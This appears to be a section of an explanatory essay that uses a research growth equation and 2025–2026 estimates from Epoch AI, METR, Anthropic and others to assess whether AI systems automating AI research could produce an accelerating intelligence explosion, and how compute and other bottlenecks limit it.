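Copying an AI system removes the need to teach each new researcher from scratch. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could create a workforce of about 20 million AI researchers this way, though the true figure could be ten times lower or higher. OpenAI has enough computers to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, where tokens are the short pieces of text that AI systems read and write. The estimate divides this total by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced in an eight-hour working day on one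 set of research tasks. It assumes that a system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

The average American researcher probably became less able as the research workforce expanded. An AI workforce can grow without this decline because a copy of an AI is as able as the original. Barak made a similar point in 2017, when he wrote that simulating even average humans in greater numbers and at higher speed would accelerate science.

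But a larger workforce is not necessarily a better one. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who agreed on their moves in an online forum, as an example of how badly humans combine their efforts. The game also suggests that 20 million mediocre AI researchers might not equal a few excellent ones, especially if they are copies that all overlook the same things.

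Engineers can also directly change an AI system's structure, training method and data, test the result, and keep whatever works. Schools, iodised salt and unleaded petrol all act on a brain whose basic design nobody can edit. Yudkowsky complained that the Flynn effect improved brains without improving the process that was improving them. An AI system that writes training software does improve that process, but it still has to find out which changes help, and that usually takes experiments.

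### The growth equation with AI researchers

These differences mainly alter one term in the growth equation: ψ, the response of research ability to technology. For American researchers, generous assumptions put ψ between 0.24 and 0.88. If A is instead the quality of AI software, and AI systems do all the research on it, an improvement that halves the computing power each AI researcher needs lets the same computers run twice as many. Doubling A therefore doubles the research effort, so ψ equals 1 by construction.

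The feedback strength λψ/β then becomes λ/β, which researchers call r. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, meaning λ exceeds β. Good's conclusion therefore follows only if the workforce grows faster than improvements get harder to find.

Setting ψ at 1 is safest when software makes AI researchers cheaper to run. When it makes them cleverer instead, ψ depends on how many ordinary researchers one cleverer researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, but call this assumption potentially questionable. IQ poses the same difficulty, because it can't be converted into research output at a fixed rate. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, ψ could be above 1.

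### Estimates for AI software

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, used the same equation in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error). Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent ranges are wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so r could easily be below 1 in two of the three fields.

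Small differences in r have large effects because they compound. The table assumes that λ = 1, that AI does all the research, and that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' figure for recent progress. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| r | Change in growth rate with each doubling | Time taken by the eleventh doubling |
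|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | × 0.74 | 7 years |
| 1.0 | × 1 | 4.5 months |
| 1.4 | × 1.22 | 19 days |
| 1.9 | × 1.39 | 5 days |

Chan and colleagues average the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculate that progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. Their λ is surprisingly high, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though one would expect some of them to duplicate each other's work, as Bell and Gray did. If λ is ¾ and r stays the same, growth still accelerates, but the tenfold speed-up takes about two and a half years.

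A λ above 1 may also mean that the estimates credit researchers with gains that partly came from something else. Computing power grew very quickly in the years that the data cover, and some software improvements only work well at a large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains to systems trained with a lot of computing power and small gains to the rest. If computing power had not grown, the same researchers might have achieved much less, and r would be lower. The measure of research effort is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that engineers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

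Google DeepMind reviewed earlier evidence in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and judged that the returns might be high enough for explosive growth, but that the evidence was not conclusive. That still seems right. The estimates for AI, unlike any for people, make acceleration plausible under full automation, but they don't make it close to certain.

### The dispute over computing power

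Researchers have to test their ideas for improving software, and testing takes computing time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released product. If each idea takes 100 computer hours to test and a company has 10,000 hours available, it can test 100 ideas, however many researchers it has.

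Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models the optimistic case. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden keep computing power constant and let better AI supply more research labour, which produces better AI. The size of the explosion depends on the initial speed-up from automation, on r, and on how far software can improve. In such a model, more thinking can substitute for more computing power, for example by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones.

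In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested whether research labour can replace computing power, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. The answer depended on what counts as an experiment. When they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest systems, they found that labour could hardly replace computing power. Extra researchers, human or artificial, would then achieve little without more computers. More efficient software doesn't solve this problem, because it reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size but increases the size of the systems that experiments must match by the same proportion. The data are thin, and nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Researchers already predict some results for large systems from very small ones.

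Even Yudkowsky allowed for a loss of this kind. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster on ordinary computers, and guessed that progress might be only 50 times faster. If that loss followed the growth equation, λ would be about 0.57, because 1,000 to the power of 0.57 is about 50. Growth would then accelerate only if β were below 0.57. That is possible, since β is 0.2 for chips, but the condition is stricter than the published estimates of r suggest.

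### The loop as it stands in 2026

ψ is below 1 for now because AI still does only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the whole loop in September 2026. They measured ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests of AI into one score, and assumed r = 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. On that basis, the loop sustains its own acceleration only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

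Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Engineers at the company later said that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, which gives a feedback strength of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably exaggerated. If the real gain was twofold, the feedback strength falls to 0.28.

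These figures overlap with the more generous estimates for people, which reach 0.47. But people's feedback took decades to take effect, and nothing suggests it was strengthening. In AI, the feedback is probably getting stronger, because each recent generation of models has helped researchers more than the one before. An average over sixteen points will understate the effect of the latest one.

### Flynn's test applied to AI

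Flynn saw no surge in discovery to match the rise in Dutch test scores, so he doubted that the Dutch had become much more intelligent. AI's scores have risen much faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The model also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the abstract reasoning test Chollet devised in 2019.

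Higher test scores were followed by achievement in this case, whereas Flynn found nothing comparable in the Netherlands. The model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts. The solved problems are better evidence than the number of manuscripts, which, like a count of patents, treats minor results the same as major ones. Mathematicians had tried and failed to solve these problems, so familiarity with the test cannot explain the solutions.

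Mathematics is also the subject in which AI should do best, because a system can attempt a problem, check its answer and learn from the result thousands of times. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid progress in software, games and mathematics, where checking is easy, and slow progress in messier work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute gave six leading models real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. The survey mostly covers weaker models than those of late 2026, and firms take time to adopt anything new, so it will have missed recent effects.

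AI passes Flynn's test clearly in mathematics but much less clearly in ordinary office work. This unevenness is consistent with his explanation of the human gains, in which some abilities rise a great deal and others hardly change.

### More output and faster improvement

Solving old problems in mathematics does not improve AI. An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up work on its own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show whether it does, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

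In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from 1 per cent or less early in the year. The rise is too steep for measurement error to explain, though the level is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Chan and colleagues cite this estimate and another from Anthropic, that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026.

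We cannot work out how much faster work gets done from AI's share of it alone. Suppose that AI does 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. The work then takes 74 per cent as long, so the pace rises by a factor of only 1.35. The gain is smaller if AI mostly does extra work that nobody would have bothered with before, and larger if it also helps people with the remaining 74 per cent.

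The same problem affects figures for code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding assistants had at least doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own employees, who knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated such gains, reported the smallest increases in value.

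Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor either, because the number of computers stays the same. In April 2026 Anthropic said that doubling its overall progress would require about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this and guessed that making each researcher about five times as fast would be enough to double progress. The estimates differ widely because neither organization had a direct measurement of how much progress depends on computing power.

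A more direct measurement came in November from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing staff and examining internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this. It tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

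This is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun to affect the pace of AI progress, and no study of people has found anything like it. But the evidence is fragile. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The scores, like IQ, have no true zero, so gaining twice as many points a year need not mean that ability is growing twice as fast.

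A doubled pace could also be a one-time increase. In the growth equation, a single gain in researchers' ability speeds up growth only temporarily, and AI assistance could do the same on a larger scale. Thorstad makes a related objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who cited Alan Turing's early success in computing as evidence that cleverer designers produce proportionally better machines. Thorstad replies that one observation can't show that a high rate of growth will last. He notes that a well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to a period of accelerating growth, predicted an infinite population by 2026.

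### Limits that people and AI share

A gap between test scores and useful ability matters for AI as it did for conscripts, but it affects self-improvement only if it involves the abilities that improve AI software. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow abilities from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. A model that can't do an office worker's job might still speed up AI research. The gap between research benchmarks and real research is more serious. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's tests of finding faults in research code, though experienced people can pass them in hours or days.

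Discoveries in AI software will also get harder to make, and some kinds will run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, engineers can make it at most twice as fast. Such a repair works only once, like adding iodine to salt. Other improvements are more like schooling, where people kept finding something to add. A company that automates its research may begin with a burst of quick repairs, which would look like the start of an intelligence explosion until the repairs were complete.

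Whatever AI doesn't improve will limit the overall gain. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI cuts one of them to 0.5 units. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the process becomes not quite twice as efficient. More computing power would help, but it needs chips, electricity and land, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

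Yudkowsky argues that clever agents find ways around such bottlenecks, and that this is why the world economy didn't stop growing when one resource or another ran short. American history supports him, since schooling and research took over from investment in machines as sources of growth. But those changes took decades, and growth held steady without accelerating. AI could find ways around limits sooner, but some limits come from how long a step takes. If every new generation of AI needs a three-month training run, faster thinking can't fit more than four generations into a year, about as many as people have in a century, unless engineers shorten the runs or improve models between them.
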